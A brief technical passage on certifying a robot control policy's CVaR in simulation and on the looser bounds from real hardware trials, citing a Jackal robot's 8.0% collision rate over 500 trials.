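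Such a test certifies the policy's CVaR in the simulator. Real trials are still needed to measure how far the hardware differs from the simulator, and they give much looser bounds. The Jackal's 8.0% collision rate corresponds to about 40 collisions in 500 trials. If the trials were independent, the true rate in that laboratory could be as high as 10% at 95% confidence.
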